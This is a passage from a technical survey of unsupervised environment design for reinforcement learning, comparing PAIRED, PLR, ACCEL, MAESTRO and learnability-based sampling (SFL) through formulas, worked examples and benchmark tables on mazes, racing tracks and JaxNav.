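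Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, pointed out that the 2020 analysis treats the game as a table of payoffs for a finite set of deterministic policies. In practice, PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks whose actions are partly random. The objective is then nonconvex for the protagonist and nonconcave for the adversary, so each can have many local optima, which shift as the other updates its weights. No known result guarantees that gradient training converges to an equilibrium under these conditions without further assumptions.

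Monette and colleagues obtained a guarantee by simplifying the adversary. Instead of building tasks, it assigns probabilities to a fixed list of them. The training problem becomes

min over x, max over y of: y · s(x) + αH(y)

In this objective, x is the agent's weights, y is the list of task probabilities, and s(x) is the agent's regret on each task. H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities, which is highest when they are equal, and α sets how much the entropy counts. For any agent, the objective has a single best y. With regrets of 0, 0, 0.7 and 0.5, as in the four mazes, and α = 0.2, the best probabilities are about 2%, 2%, 70% and 26%. Without the entropy term, the adversary would put all the probability on the moderate maze.

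Monette and colleagues proved that if the adversary learns much faster than the agent, training will find a policy at which the gradient of the worst-case objective is smaller than any chosen ε. The number of steps is of order

Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴)

where Δ measures how far the starting policy is from the optimum and ℓ how sharply the gradients can change. This is the field's first convergence guarantee, but it promises less than minimax regret. A small gradient means that small changes to the policy would barely help, while a very different policy might still be much better. The theorem also concerns the best policy found during the run, which need not be the last one. And the bound is very loose. With 4,000 tasks and α = 0.05, the values used for mazes, ℓ is at least 200, and the bound grows with its cube.

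The proof also requires bounded rewards, a smooth policy network that gives every action some minimum probability, plain gradient steps, and a score on which any gain for the adversary is a loss for the agent. Regret meets the last condition, but learnability doesn't. The practical version of the algorithm drops several of these requirements. For example, it uses PPO and usually replaces low-scoring tasks on the list with new ones. It beat earlier methods on two of three benchmarks. In mazes, where Monette and colleagues could calculate regret exactly, training on regret gave by far the best results on the hardest solvable tasks. In XLand-Minigrid, a grid-world version of XLand, only learnability gave a large improvement, and the theorem doesn't cover it. They also noted that chance or limited observation can leave regret that training can't remove, a problem called regret stagnation.

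### The 2020 results and a later correction

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on mazes that none of them had trained on, with ten attempts by each of five agents per method. The two hardest, Labyrinth and Maze, were human designs with long winding routes:

| Training method | Labyrinth solved | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Worst-case teacher | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

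During training, the PAIRED adversary gradually built mazes with more walls and longer routes, and the protagonist went on to solve longer mazes than agents trained with the other methods.

However, these figures don't show that PAIRED beats random mazes in general, because much of the difference may have come from the number of walls. Jiang and colleagues, including Dennis, later reported that the domain-randomisation baseline had placed up to 25 walls per maze, while PAIRED's adversary could place up to 50. When both had 50, PAIRED did worse than domain randomisation, because random mazes with that many walls have enough structure to teach useful navigation. When both had 25, PAIRED's mean return over eight test mazes was 0.2 and domain randomisation's was 0.4. The 25-wall comparison lasted 250 million steps, against 3 billion in the original PAIRED experiment, so part of PAIRED's low score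 may reflect slow learning.

The comparison with a worst-case teacher doesn't have this problem. Dennis and colleagues also ran it on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the adversary applied extra twisting forces to the joints at every time step. They capped these forces at a tenth of the robot's own strength, then raised the cap to its full strength over 300 training iterations. At that point, the worst-case adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible because it had to leave the antagonist able to succeed. When the researchers then varied the robot's mass and the friction of the ground, the PAIRED agents coped better.

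### Tracks that merely favour the antagonist

Jiang and colleagues also tried PAIRED on a car-racing game. The adversary placed up to 12 control points to define a closed track, and the agents drove using an overhead image of the car. After 5 million steps, the researchers tested the protagonists on 20 tracks modelled on Formula One circuits.

PAIRED did badly here. Its adversary increasingly built simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. A large performance gap between the agents can mean that a task is hard but solvable, as intended, or that the protagonist is bad at an easy task. In the second case, the adversary earns a high reward for an easy track and has no incentive to build anything else until the protagonist improves.

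*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes one such breakdown. Track complexity fell sharply after about 2 million steps. At 5 million steps, the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks that the antagonist drove well, even though both had trained on the same tracks with the same learning algorithm. An unlucky early sequence of tasks had apparently left the protagonist unable to recover.

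Jiang and colleagues' remedy, REPAIRED, gives each agent a store of high-regret tasks and trains it only on those. It did much better than PAIRED on the Formula One tracks but still did worse than domain randomisation.

### An adversary that is hard to train

Even when the two agents are evenly matched, the adversary has a difficult learning problem. It makes up to 52 placements in a maze and then receives a single reward, which doesn't show which placements mattered. It chooses among 169 squares each time, so it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible mazes. Because both agents keep learning, a maze that produced a high reward earlier in training may later produce none.

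How the adversary builds a maze can determine whether the adversary learns. Dennis and colleagues tried a version that chose the contents of the grid square by square. The protagonists trained with it solved mazes with routes averaging only about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the usual method. The researchers suspected that an untrained adversary of this kind produces mostly impossible mazes, on which both agents score zero, so the adversary gets no signal to improve.

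An adversary can also stop exploring too early. Mediratta and colleagues found that its choices often narrowed to a few designs before training had finished. In one maze experiment, it built emptier and emptier grids. They tested two main remedies. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewarded the adversary and both agents for keeping their action probabilities spread out. The second was behavioural cloning, which pulls one agent's action probabilities toward the other's. Since the antagonist has usually solved the task already, it can demonstrate it to the protagonist.

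| Version | Formula One tracks, mean return | Mazes with up to 25 walls, solved | Mazes with up to 60 walls, solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| Protagonist copies antagonist | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Entropy bonus, protagonist copies | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Entropy bonus, both copy each other | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Best method without a trained adversary | 531 | 64% | 61% |

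The entropy bonus helped in every environment. Cloning was less predictable, as the arrangement that worked best on the racing tracks was mediocre in mazes. Cloning may help a protagonist that has fallen far behind, as in car racing, but otherwise have little effect or do some harm. It also makes the two agents more alike, which shrinks the performance difference that the adversary learns from. Both fixes therefore need tuning for each environment, and in mazes the tuned versions only approached the methods in the last row, which replay or edit tasks and estimate regret from a single agent.

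The win on the racing tracks looks reliable. Mediratta and colleagues used three of the 20 test tracks to choose their settings, but excluding them barely changes the averages, which become 639 and 525. They also replaced the trained adversary with random edits to earlier tasks, but still used the two agents to estimate regret. This method solved 50% of the mazes, about as many as PAIRED with an entropy bonus, and again fewer than ACCEL. On a version of POET's walker task, it did better than PAIRED but worse than ACCEL.

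### A teacher for small budgets

PAIRED's adversary chooses tasks without seeing what the protagonist can do. It learns about the protagonist only through its own reward, after the task is finished. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, gave the teacher a direct view. Their method, SHED, first tests the student on a fixed set of 10 or 15 evaluation tasks. The teacher reads the scores and chooses the parameters of the next training task. The student trains on that task and repeats the tests, and the change in its scores determines the teacher's reward:

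reward = Σ(p′ᵢ − pᵢ) − η · cv

Here pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the student's scores on evaluation task i before and after training. The term cv is the standard deviation of the changes divided by their mean, and η is its weight. If a student gains 10 points on each of two tasks, the total gain is 20 and cv is 0. If it gains 25 on one and loses 5 on the other, the total gain is still 20, but cv is about 2.1, so the teacher earns less. This reward measures learning progress, penalizes uneven progress, and does not use regret or a second agent.

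Each step of the teacher's learning requires a full round of student training, so collecting data for the teacher takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic data, to predict how a student's scores would change after training on a given task. The teacher learned from a mixture of real and predicted results. It practised on 50 students, one after another, and each student trained on only 50 tasks.

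In the final round, SHED's students had the best average results on unseen tasks in a lunar-landing game, the two-legged walker and mazes, ahead of PAIRED, ACCEL and domain randomisation. Removing the diffusion model made the results worse. But the conditions suited SHED. Each student received about 1,000 updates, whereas ACCEL's original experiments used 30,000, so the comparison is little evidence about longer training. The budget of 50 also leaves out the repeated tests on the evaluation tasks, and the teacher first needed about 2,500 training tasks. This preparation is much easier to justify when training many students than when training one.

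SHED also avoids having to place walls on 169 squares. Its teacher chose only a few general features of each maze, such as its size and number of turns, and ChatGPT then drew a maze to match. Li and colleagues acknowledged that their approach may lose its advantage when the teacher has many parameters to set.

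## How do replay and editing find useful tasks without a trained teacher?

PAIRED and SHED have to train a teacher before it can propose useful tasks. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) instead draws tasks at random, scores each one from the student's own results, and replays high-scoring tasks more often. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small changes to high-scoring tasks and keeps the changed versions that score well.

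### Drawing, scoring and replaying

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) describes PLR, a method designed for simulators that build each task from an identifying number, such as a random seed. PLR does not control what the simulator builds and only needs to be able to reload the same task. Before each rollout, it either draws a new task or replays one from a buffer, which stores earlier tasks with their latest scores. After the rollout, it updates the task's score. When the buffer is full, PLR replaces the stored task with the lowest replay probability if the new task scores higher than that stored task.

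A score describes the student as it was when it last played the task, so old scores become unreliable. PLR therefore also favours tasks that the student hasn't played for a long time. The probability of replaying task i is

P(i) = (1 − ρ) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

Here rankᵢ is task i's position when PLR sorts the buffer by score, where 1 is the highest score. The temperature β sets how strongly PLR favours high-scoring tasks, with smaller values favouring them more. The counter c is the number of rollouts so far, and Cᵢ is its value when the student last played task i, so c − Cᵢ is the task's staleness. The weight ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how much staleness counts.

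Suppose the buffer holds five mazes, with β and ρ both at 0.3:

| Maze | Score | Rank | Rollouts since last played | Probability from score | Probability from staleness | Replay probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 2 | 87.8% | 2% | 62% |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 10 | 8.7% | 10% | 9% |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 5 | 2.3% | 5% | 3% |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 50 | 0.9% | 50% | 16% |
| E | 0.00 | 5 | 33 | 0.4% | 33% | 10% |

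Maze A's replay probability is 0.7 × 87.8% + 0.3 × 2%, or about 62%. Maze D has a low score but a higher replay probability than B, because D's score is 50 rollouts old. If the student has improved since then and can now sometimes solve D, one replay may move it up the ranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so raising A's score from 0.40 to 4 would change nothing. With β at 0.1, the value in the 2020 experiments, the top-ranked task gets 99.9% of the score-based probability. It loses that position once the student masters it and its score falls.

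In 2020, Jiang and colleagues tested PLR on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated tasks. Their agents trained on 200 tasks per game for 25 million steps and then played unseen tasks. Over ten runs per game, PLR's test returns averaged 28% more than those from uniform sampling of the training tasks, with significant gains in 10 games. Combining PLR with a method that alters the agent's input images raised the gain to 76%. A version that scored tasks by the slope of recent returns, as Matiisen and colleagues did, gained only 3%. Both parts of the formula were necessary, since replay by score alone or staleness alone did worse than uniform sampling.

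PLR also produced an easy-to-hard order without any information about difficulty. On one set of mazes with locked doors and other obstructions, replay shifted towards harder tasks during training, and the final test return was 0.85, against 0.53 for uniform sampling. On another set, where the agent had to pass through several rooms, the final returns were almost the same, 0.81 and 0.80. Jiang pointed out that PLR needs records only for the tasks in its buffer, whereas methods based on learning progress have to track the student's results on every task or type of task.

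### Estimating regret from one agent

The original PLR scores a task by how wrong the student's value function was. The student trains this function, V(s), alongside its policy to predict the return it will earn from state s onwards. Returns keep differing from the prediction on a maze that the student solves only sometimes, but on a maze it never solves, the prediction correctly settles near zero. Prediction errors are therefore largest near the limit of the student's ability, at least when chance plays little part in the outcome.

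A large error doesn't always mean large regret, however. If a task's outcome depends on a coin toss, the predictions will keep missing even when no policy could do better. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues replaced the original score with two estimates of regret, neither of which needs PAIRED's second agent. The first is positive value loss:

PVL = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)^(k−t) · δₖ , 0 ), where δₖ = rₖ + γV(sₖ₊₁) − V(sₖ)

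T is the number of steps in the rollout, rₖ the reward at step k, sₖ the state at that step, and γ the discount factor. δₖ measures how much better or worse step k turned out than the value function predicted. The inner sum adds these errors from step t to the end of the rollout, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later errors. Taking the maximum with 0 leaves out steps from which the result was worse than predicted.

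The other estimate, maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC), uses the student's best past result:

MaxMC = (1/T) · Σₜ ( R_max − V(sₜ) )

R_max is the highest return the student has earned on this task so far in training.

For example, a student might predict returns of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 at the three steps of a rollout in a maze. With γ and λ set to 1, if it reaches the goal and earns 0.8, the return exceeds the predictions by 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and positive value loss is the average of these differences, 0.43. If it fails, all the differences are negative and positive value loss is 0. But if the student has earned 0.8 on the same maze before, MaxMC is 0.43 even after the failure.

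Positive value loss depends heavily on what the student currently does. A student that always takes the same detour, earns 0.5 and predicts 0.5 has no positive value loss, even if a shorter route would earn 0.8. MaxMC detects the missing 0.3 only if the student has found the shorter route at least once. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) points out that R_max approaches the best possible return only after enough attempts. It also says MaxMC is usable only when all the reward comes at the final step, because R_max covers the whole rollout while V(sₜ) covers only the reward still to come. For tasks with rewards along the way, Jiang and colleagues avoided this mismatch by comparing R_max with the prediction at the start, V(s₀).

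Neither estimate is certain to pick tasks the student can learn from. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) found that in the most complex version of Kinetix, a collection of simulated physics tasks, positive value loss stayed high on tasks with low solve rates and low learnability.

### Generators and curators

PLR and PAIRED seem to have little in common, but Jiang and colleagues fitted both into a framework that they called dual curriculum design. It has two teachers, a generator that makes new tasks and a curator that selects from existing ones. Either can be absent or purely random:

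| Method | Generator | Curator |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | Random | None |
| PAIRED | Network trained to maximise regret | None |
| PLR | Random | Replays high-scoring tasks |
| REPAIRED | Network trained to maximise regret | Replays high-regret tasks |
| ACCEL | Random, plus edits to replayed tasks | Replays high-regret tasks |

A trained generator can in principle build tasks that random search would almost never find, but it changes only gradually, while a curator can change a task's priority after a single rollout.

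The framework also gave PLR a theoretical guarantee. Suppose a share q of the student's training rollouts comes from a curator that maximises regret, and the rest comes from a random generator. If the student and both teachers reach a Nash equilibrium, the student's largest regret is at most

2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − q)

above the lowest value any policy can achieve, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest possible returns. In a maze with returns between 0 and 1, replaying half the time gives a bound of 1. Regret can't exceed 1 there anyway, so this guarantees nothing. At q = 0.95 the bound is 0.1, and at q = 1 it is zero.

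### Why less training data can help

The buffer needs a supply of new tasks, so PLR has to keep drawing them. In Robust PLR, often written PLR⊥, the student plays new random tasks just to score them, and updates its policy only after replayed tasks. When half the rollouts are replays, the student doesn't train on the other half of its experience.

Jiang and colleagues built a small example to show how learning from the random tasks can do harm. The table fills in their example with numbers. There are two special tasks and a very large number of ordinary ones. The student has to choose a policy without knowing which task it faces, though it may choose at random between policies:

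| Policy | Special task 1 | Special task 2 | Any ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in task 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialist in task 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Compromise favouring task 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Compromise favouring task 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Alternating at random between the two specialists gives a regret of 0.5 on each special task and 0.3 on the ordinary ones, and no policy has a smaller maximum regret. Alternating between the compromises gives a regret of 0.7 on the special tasks.

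The curator replays the two special tasks equally often, since they have the highest regret. If the student also learns from random tasks half the time, nearly all of them ordinary, a specialist earns 0.25 on average and a compromise earns 0.30. Training then favours the compromises, which leaves the student with the larger regret. If the student learns only from replays, a specialist earns 0.50 on average and a compromise earns 0.30, so training favours the specialists.

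The example also shows that minimax regret is the wrong aim for someone who cares only about average performance, because the compromises do better on ordinary tasks, which are almost all of the tasks. As with PAIRED, the guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, which training may not reach. It also assumes that the curator has access to the true regret, whereas PLR estimates regret and can replay only tasks that it has already drawn. PLR's staleness term also makes it replay some tasks with low scores.

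### Mazes and racing tracks

Jiang and colleagues compared the methods on mazes with up to 25 walls and on their car-racing game. They trained ten agents per method and tested them on unfamiliar mazes and on the Formula One tracks:

| Training method | Mean return, eight test mazes | Mean return, 20 racing tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| REPAIRED | 0.4 | 293 |
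| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

The stronger evidence for robust PLR comes from racing, where it did significantly better than every other method, although its students made only half as many policy updates as those trained with PLR. In the mazes, its advantage over PLR was no larger than the standard error. When the researchers doubled robust PLR's training steps to give both methods the same number of updates, its mean return rose to 0.7 and the advantage became significant.

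Random search found useful tasks easily in both settings. A random racing track sometimes includes a hairpin bend like those on a real circuit. When the researchers allowed 50 walls per maze, agents trained with domain randomisation and with each of the replay methods solved most of the test mazes after about 500 million steps, so selection made little difference. Selection should matter most when useful tasks are uncommon but still turn up now and then, because a method can only select from the tasks that turn up.

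### ACCEL edits the tasks it replays

ACCEL, which *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* introduced in 2022, addresses this limit by building on tasks that have already scored well. It extends robust PLR by making a copy of each replayed task, with a few random changes, after the student has trained on it. The student plays the copy without learning from it, and the copy enters the buffer if its positive value loss is high enough. This works if small edits usually change regret only slightly, so that edited copies of a useful task are often useful too.

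In the maze experiments, ACCEL began with empty rooms, which are useful only while the student is still learning to walk to the goal. Each round of editing made five changes, which could add a wall, remove one or move the goal. An edited maze with the goal sealed off would score low, because the student could never do better there than it predicted. One with a wall across the direct route might score high, and further edits could then make the detour longer.

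*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* follows one maze through 63 generations of edits and tests four saved versions of the student on it, taken after 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 policy updates. At generation 27, all four could solve the maze, and its positive value loss was highest for the earliest version. By generation 63, only the versions from 15,000 and 20,000 updates earned a high return. The later generations had the highest positive value loss for the latest version, so the edits had kept producing mazes that suited the student as it improved.

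Edits can also stop a student from memorising a route. In one family of mazes, three versions look similar from the start, but the student can go up or left in the first, has to go left in the second, and finds the left path blocked in the third.

The maze tests used five agents per method, each with 20,000 policy updates, and 12 unfamiliar mazes. The walker tests used ten agents per method, each with 30,000 updates, and six kinds of terrain:

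| Training method | Test mazes solved | Walker, mean return |
|---|---|---|
| ACCEL, starting with simple tasks | 90% | 203 |
| ACCEL, starting with random tasks | 88% | 141 |
| Robust PLR | 71% | 103 |
| Domain randomisation | 62% | 61 |

Starting with simple tasks made little difference in the mazes but a large difference for the walker. Many random walker courses are too hard for a beginner, which may learn to stand still. In the mazes, most of the gain came from editing. When the researchers replaced the edits with an equal number of new random mazes, the share of test mazes solved after 10,000 updates fell from 79% to 58%. Random edits followed by selection also did at least as well as edits chosen by a network trained to raise positive value loss, which reached 74%.

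The same maze agents then attempted a maze of 51 by 51 squares after training on grids of 15 by 15. ACCEL's agents solved it in 53% of attempts and robust PLR's in 25%. The successful agents roughly followed the rule of keeping to the left-hand wall. At 101 by 101 squares, ACCEL's success rate fell to 8% and robust PLR's to 4%.

Editing can let the descendants of a few tasks take over the buffer. In a small grid world with lava, the researchers compared a 4,000-task buffer that received no new random tasks with a 10,000-task buffer that did. The descendants of just ten tasks made up a larger share of the high-regret tasks in the smaller buffer, and the agent trained on it did worse in tests. The comparison doesn't show whether the buffer's size or the lack of new random tasks mattered more, because both differed.

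### One generalist or many specialists

ACCEL evolves its tasks as POET does, but it trains one agent on all of them, so it needs much less computation. Each ACCEL run used a single GPU, while POET had needed hundreds of processor cores. The ACCEL paper gives inconsistent figures for how much training experience ACCEL used relative to POET, under 0.05% in the introduction and under 0.5% later.

Training on many tasks didn't seem to make the agent worse at a particular one. On a standard hard walker course, ACCEL's agents had an average return of 236. An agent with the same network and learning algorithm reached 239 after training only on that course for a billion steps.

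ACCEL's success rate on extremely challenging courses was only 12%, though robust PLR's was just 1%. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* acknowledges that POET's specialists may solve courses that ACCEL's generalist can't. POET therefore remains the more natural choice for finding solutions to individual extreme courses, and ACCEL for training an agent to handle courses that nobody has specified in advance.

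### Tasks that include an opponent

In a competitive game, the difficulty of a task also depends on the other player. An open arena may be hard against an opponent that attacks head-on, while winding corridors may be hard against one that hides. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrated why a teacher should choose the arena and the opponent together. Their example lists the student's regret for each pair:

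| | Arena 1 | Arena 2 | Arena 3 | Arena 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

A teacher that separately picks the arena and the opponent with the highest average regret gets arena 3 and opponent C, a pair with a regret of 0.4. The pair with the most regret is arena 1 and opponent A, at 0.6, although neither has the highest average.

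MAESTRO extends robust PLR to such pairs. It regularly saves a frozen copy of the student as a future opponent and gives each copy its own buffer of arenas. Scores stored for play against the student's current self would soon be wrong, because that opponent keeps changing. For each rollout, MAESTRO usually picks the opponent whose buffer contains the arena with the highest estimated regret, but every other opponent has some chance of being picked. It then replays an arena from that opponent's buffer or tries a new one, and the student learns only from the replays.

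Samvelyan and colleagues proved a guarantee for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players can see everything and training reaches equilibrium, the student plays a Nash equilibrium strategy in every arena the curriculum uses.

MAESTRO was tested on LaserTag, a grid game in which two agents try to tag each other, and on a two-car version of the racing game. The six rival methods combined either domain randomisation or robust PLR with one of three ways of choosing opponents. Agents from all the methods played one another on 13 unfamiliar LaserTag arenas (ten training runs per method) and 21 Formula One tracks (five runs per method). MAESTRO's agents had the highest average returns in both games. In a smaller comparison on four arenas and three tracks, they also beat specialists trained only on the test arena or track for the same number of updates.

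MAESTRO's curriculum in LaserTag changed with the opponents. Early in training, it favoured larger grids, which are harder to navigate. Once stronger opponents had joined the population, it moved to smaller grids with many walls, where the two players met sooner and more often.

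## Which score best predicts what a task will teach?

PLR, ACCEL and MAESTRO all choose tasks by estimated regret, so a poor estimate leads to training on the wrong tasks. Rutherford and colleagues compared the two common estimates, positive value loss and MaxMC, with how well a trained agent performed on the tasks. Neither estimate reliably identified the tasks that the agent solved only some of the time.

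### Regret estimates against solve rates

The check used JaxNav, a simulator in which a wheeled robot must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The robot receives the direction of the goal and measures distances with a laser scanner that reaches 6 metres on an 11-metre map, so it never sees the whole layout.

Rutherford and colleagues ran the best agent that PLR had trained with MaxMC on random maps and collected 2,500 of them, with equal numbers in each of ten bands of solve rate from 0 to 1. They then ran the agent on these maps again and plotted each map's scores against its solve rate. A useful score should be low when the solve rate is near 0 or 1 and high in between. MaxMC did not correlate with learnability, p(1−p), where p is the solve rate. It rose slightly with the solve rate, although true regret falls as an agent succeeds more often. Positive value loss correlated weakly with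 learnability, but it varied so much that many solved maps scored as high as maps the agent was still learning.

The tasks that each method stored during training show the consequences:

| Source of tasks | Mean solve rate | Median solve rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 85% | 96% | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 84% | 98% | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 94% | 95% | 0.01 |
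| ACCEL, MaxMC | 97% | 100% | 0.01 |
| Random draw | 69% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Random draw, then selection by learnability | 59% | 61% | 0.22 |

By this measure, the replay buffers were hardly more useful than a random draw.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's value function causes the problem, since both estimates depend on its predictions. If two corridors give the same laser readings but only one leads to the goal, the agent's best prediction is an average of their returns. Suppose the agent predicts 0.7 on a map that it always solves for a return of 1. Positive value loss will stay near 0.3, although the agent has nothing left to learn there.

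They did not test this explanation directly, for example by giving the agent better value estimates. But two of their experiments suggest that the problem lies in the estimates rather than in regret itself. In one, they used only solvable maps and scored them by 1−p, which approximates true regret. The resulting agents did about as well as those trained on learnability. Without the solvability check, the same score favoured impossible maps and worked badly. In the other experiment, they replaced MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL, and both methods improved.

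True regret can also mislead. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) showed that once an agent has reached the lowest possible maximum regret, a regret-maximising teacher keeps choosing tasks on which the agent can't improve, even if other tasks could still teach it something. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) nevertheless uses a regret estimate, positive value loss, to decide where its curriculum should spend more training.

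### Chance of success times room for improvement

Learnability has a simple rationale when success pays 1 and failure pays 0. The solve rate p is the chance that the next rollout gives the agent a success to learn from. The solve rate can still rise by 1−p, if perfect performance is possible. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of expected improvement:

| Solve rate p | Room for improvement, 1−p | Learnability, p(1−p) |
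|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

On a task that a perfect agent would always solve, the middle column is also the agent's regret, so learnability is regret multiplied by the probability of success. Learnability is also the variance of a reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so it is zero exactly when every rollout returns the same reward.

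Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, derived a more general form of the score in two simple settings. In one, each task consists of a single choice between two actions. The right action reaches the goal with probability p\*, and the wrong one never does. If the agent picks the right action with probability q, its solve rate is p = q·p\*. The agent learns by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that here changes the policy only after a success. Each success moves the policy's weights towards those of the best policy by an amount proportional to 1−q, so the expected progress from one attempt is

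2η · p · (1 − q) = 2η · p · (1 − p/p\*)

where η is the learning rate. If every task can be solved with certainty, p\* is 1 and the expression becomes 2η·p(1−p). Choosing the task with the highest learnability is then the greedy choice, because it gives the largest expected improvement at the next update.

The other setting describes the agent only by its solve rates. A success closes a fraction a of the gap to a perfect solve rate, and a failure closes a smaller fraction b. The expected gain is

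(1 − p) · (a·p + b·(1 − p))

If failures teach nothing, b is 0 and this is again proportional to learnability. But if a failure teaches a fifth as much as a success, the best solve rate drops from 0.5 to 0.375. If it teaches half as much as a success, the best task is one the agent never solves. The peak at 0.5 therefore depends on how much an agent learns from failure, which techniques such as hindsight relabelling can increase. Both derivations also assume that practising one task has no effect on any other, but a curriculum relies on skills carrying over from one task to another.

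Experiments support the general shape of the score more than its exact peak. Tzannetos and colleagues trained agents on BasicKarel, a set of 24,000 grid puzzles that an agent solves with six basic commands. After a million training steps, selecting tasks by p(1−p) gave an average reward of 0.76, and uniform sampling gave 0.64. Selecting by p alone, which favours easy tasks, gave 0.11, and selecting by 1−p alone gave 0.01. In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues got the best results when they moved the score's peak to 0.6 and poor results when they moved it to 0.99. They also tried giving the same score to every task with a solve rate strictly between 0 and 1. This did worse than learnability but beat the regret-based methods in JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, so much of the benefit seems to come from leaving out tasks that the agent always or never solves.

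### Sampling For Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues built a training method around the score and named it Sampling For Learnability (SFL). With their JaxNav settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random maps.
2. Run the current policy on each map for 2,000 steps, without updating it, and record the solve rate.
3. Calculate p(1−p) for each map and keep the 100 highest-scoring maps.
4. Train the policy for 50 updates on maps drawn uniformly from those 100.
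5. Replace the 100 maps by starting again from step 1.

SFL's settings differ between environments. In plain grid mazes, for example, it tests 25,000 candidates, and half of the training tasks are new random mazes. SFL doesn't use the value function to score tasks, and it doesn't need PLR's staleness term because it rebuilds the whole buffer at regular intervals. Rebuilding less often made the results worse.

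Scoring takes a lot of simulation. In JaxNav, each round uses 10 million steps to find maps, more than the roughly 6.6 million used in the 50 updates that follow. The extra running time was small, though, because the simulator runs thousands of maps in parallel on a graphics processor and the scoring rollouts need no gradient calculations. A full SFL run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR and 84 for robust PLR. But with four robots on each map, SFL took about 25 hours and ACCEL about 18. The method would be much less attractive with a slow simulator or a physical robot.

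Tzannetos and colleagues tried to avoid the extra rollouts by replacing the measured solve rate with the value function's prediction. In a task where the agent steers a point through a gap, scoring with rollouts raised the total from 1 million steps to 17.4 million and gave an average reward of 0.84. The value-based version used no extra steps and reached 0.71. It worked well in their fully observed tasks, but it relies on the same kind of prediction that Rutherford and colleagues blamed for the errors in JaxNav.

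SFL also requires tasks with only two outcomes. Monette and colleagues extended learnability to other rewards by multiplying the standard deviation of a task's returns by a bell curve centred on the average return across all stored tasks. They added the bell curve because, in several environments, returns varied widely on tasks the agent did very badly on. The extension still assumes a deterministic environment.

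### Rare successes and coin flips

A measured solve rate may be far from the true one. If each rollout in a maze lasts 250 steps, 2,000 steps allow eight rollouts. An agent with a true solve rate of 0.02 on a task will fail all eight with probability 0.98⁸, or about 85%, and the task will then look impossible. The agent would need about 150 rollouts to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

This error often does little harm, because a task with p = 0.02 has a true learnability of only about 0.02 and would rarely reach the top of the list anyway. It matters more when most of the useful tasks are that hard. The estimated learnability can also be too high. A task with a true solve rate of 0.1 has about a 0.5% chance of four successes in eight rollouts, so among 1,000 such tasks, about five will get the maximum score.

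More rollouts can't fix the score of a task that depends on chance. If the reward depends on a coin toss that the agent can neither predict nor influence, the solve rate will stay at 0.5, and the task will always have the highest possible learnability. The more general score that Tzannetos and colleagues derived, p(p\*−p), is zero for this task, because the best achievable solve rate, p\*, is also 0.5. But p\* is usually unknown, so in practice they set it to 1, which gives the task the highest score again. They suggested estimating p\* from the agent's best rollouts. For a coin toss, those are the lucky ones, so the estimate would also be 1.

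### Learning progress and its noise

Learning progress, the recent change in an agent's performance on a task, doesn't require knowing p\*. Practice doesn't change the solve rate on the coin toss, so its true learning progress is zero. A task whose solve rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 has positive progress, although its learnability is almost the same as the coin toss's.

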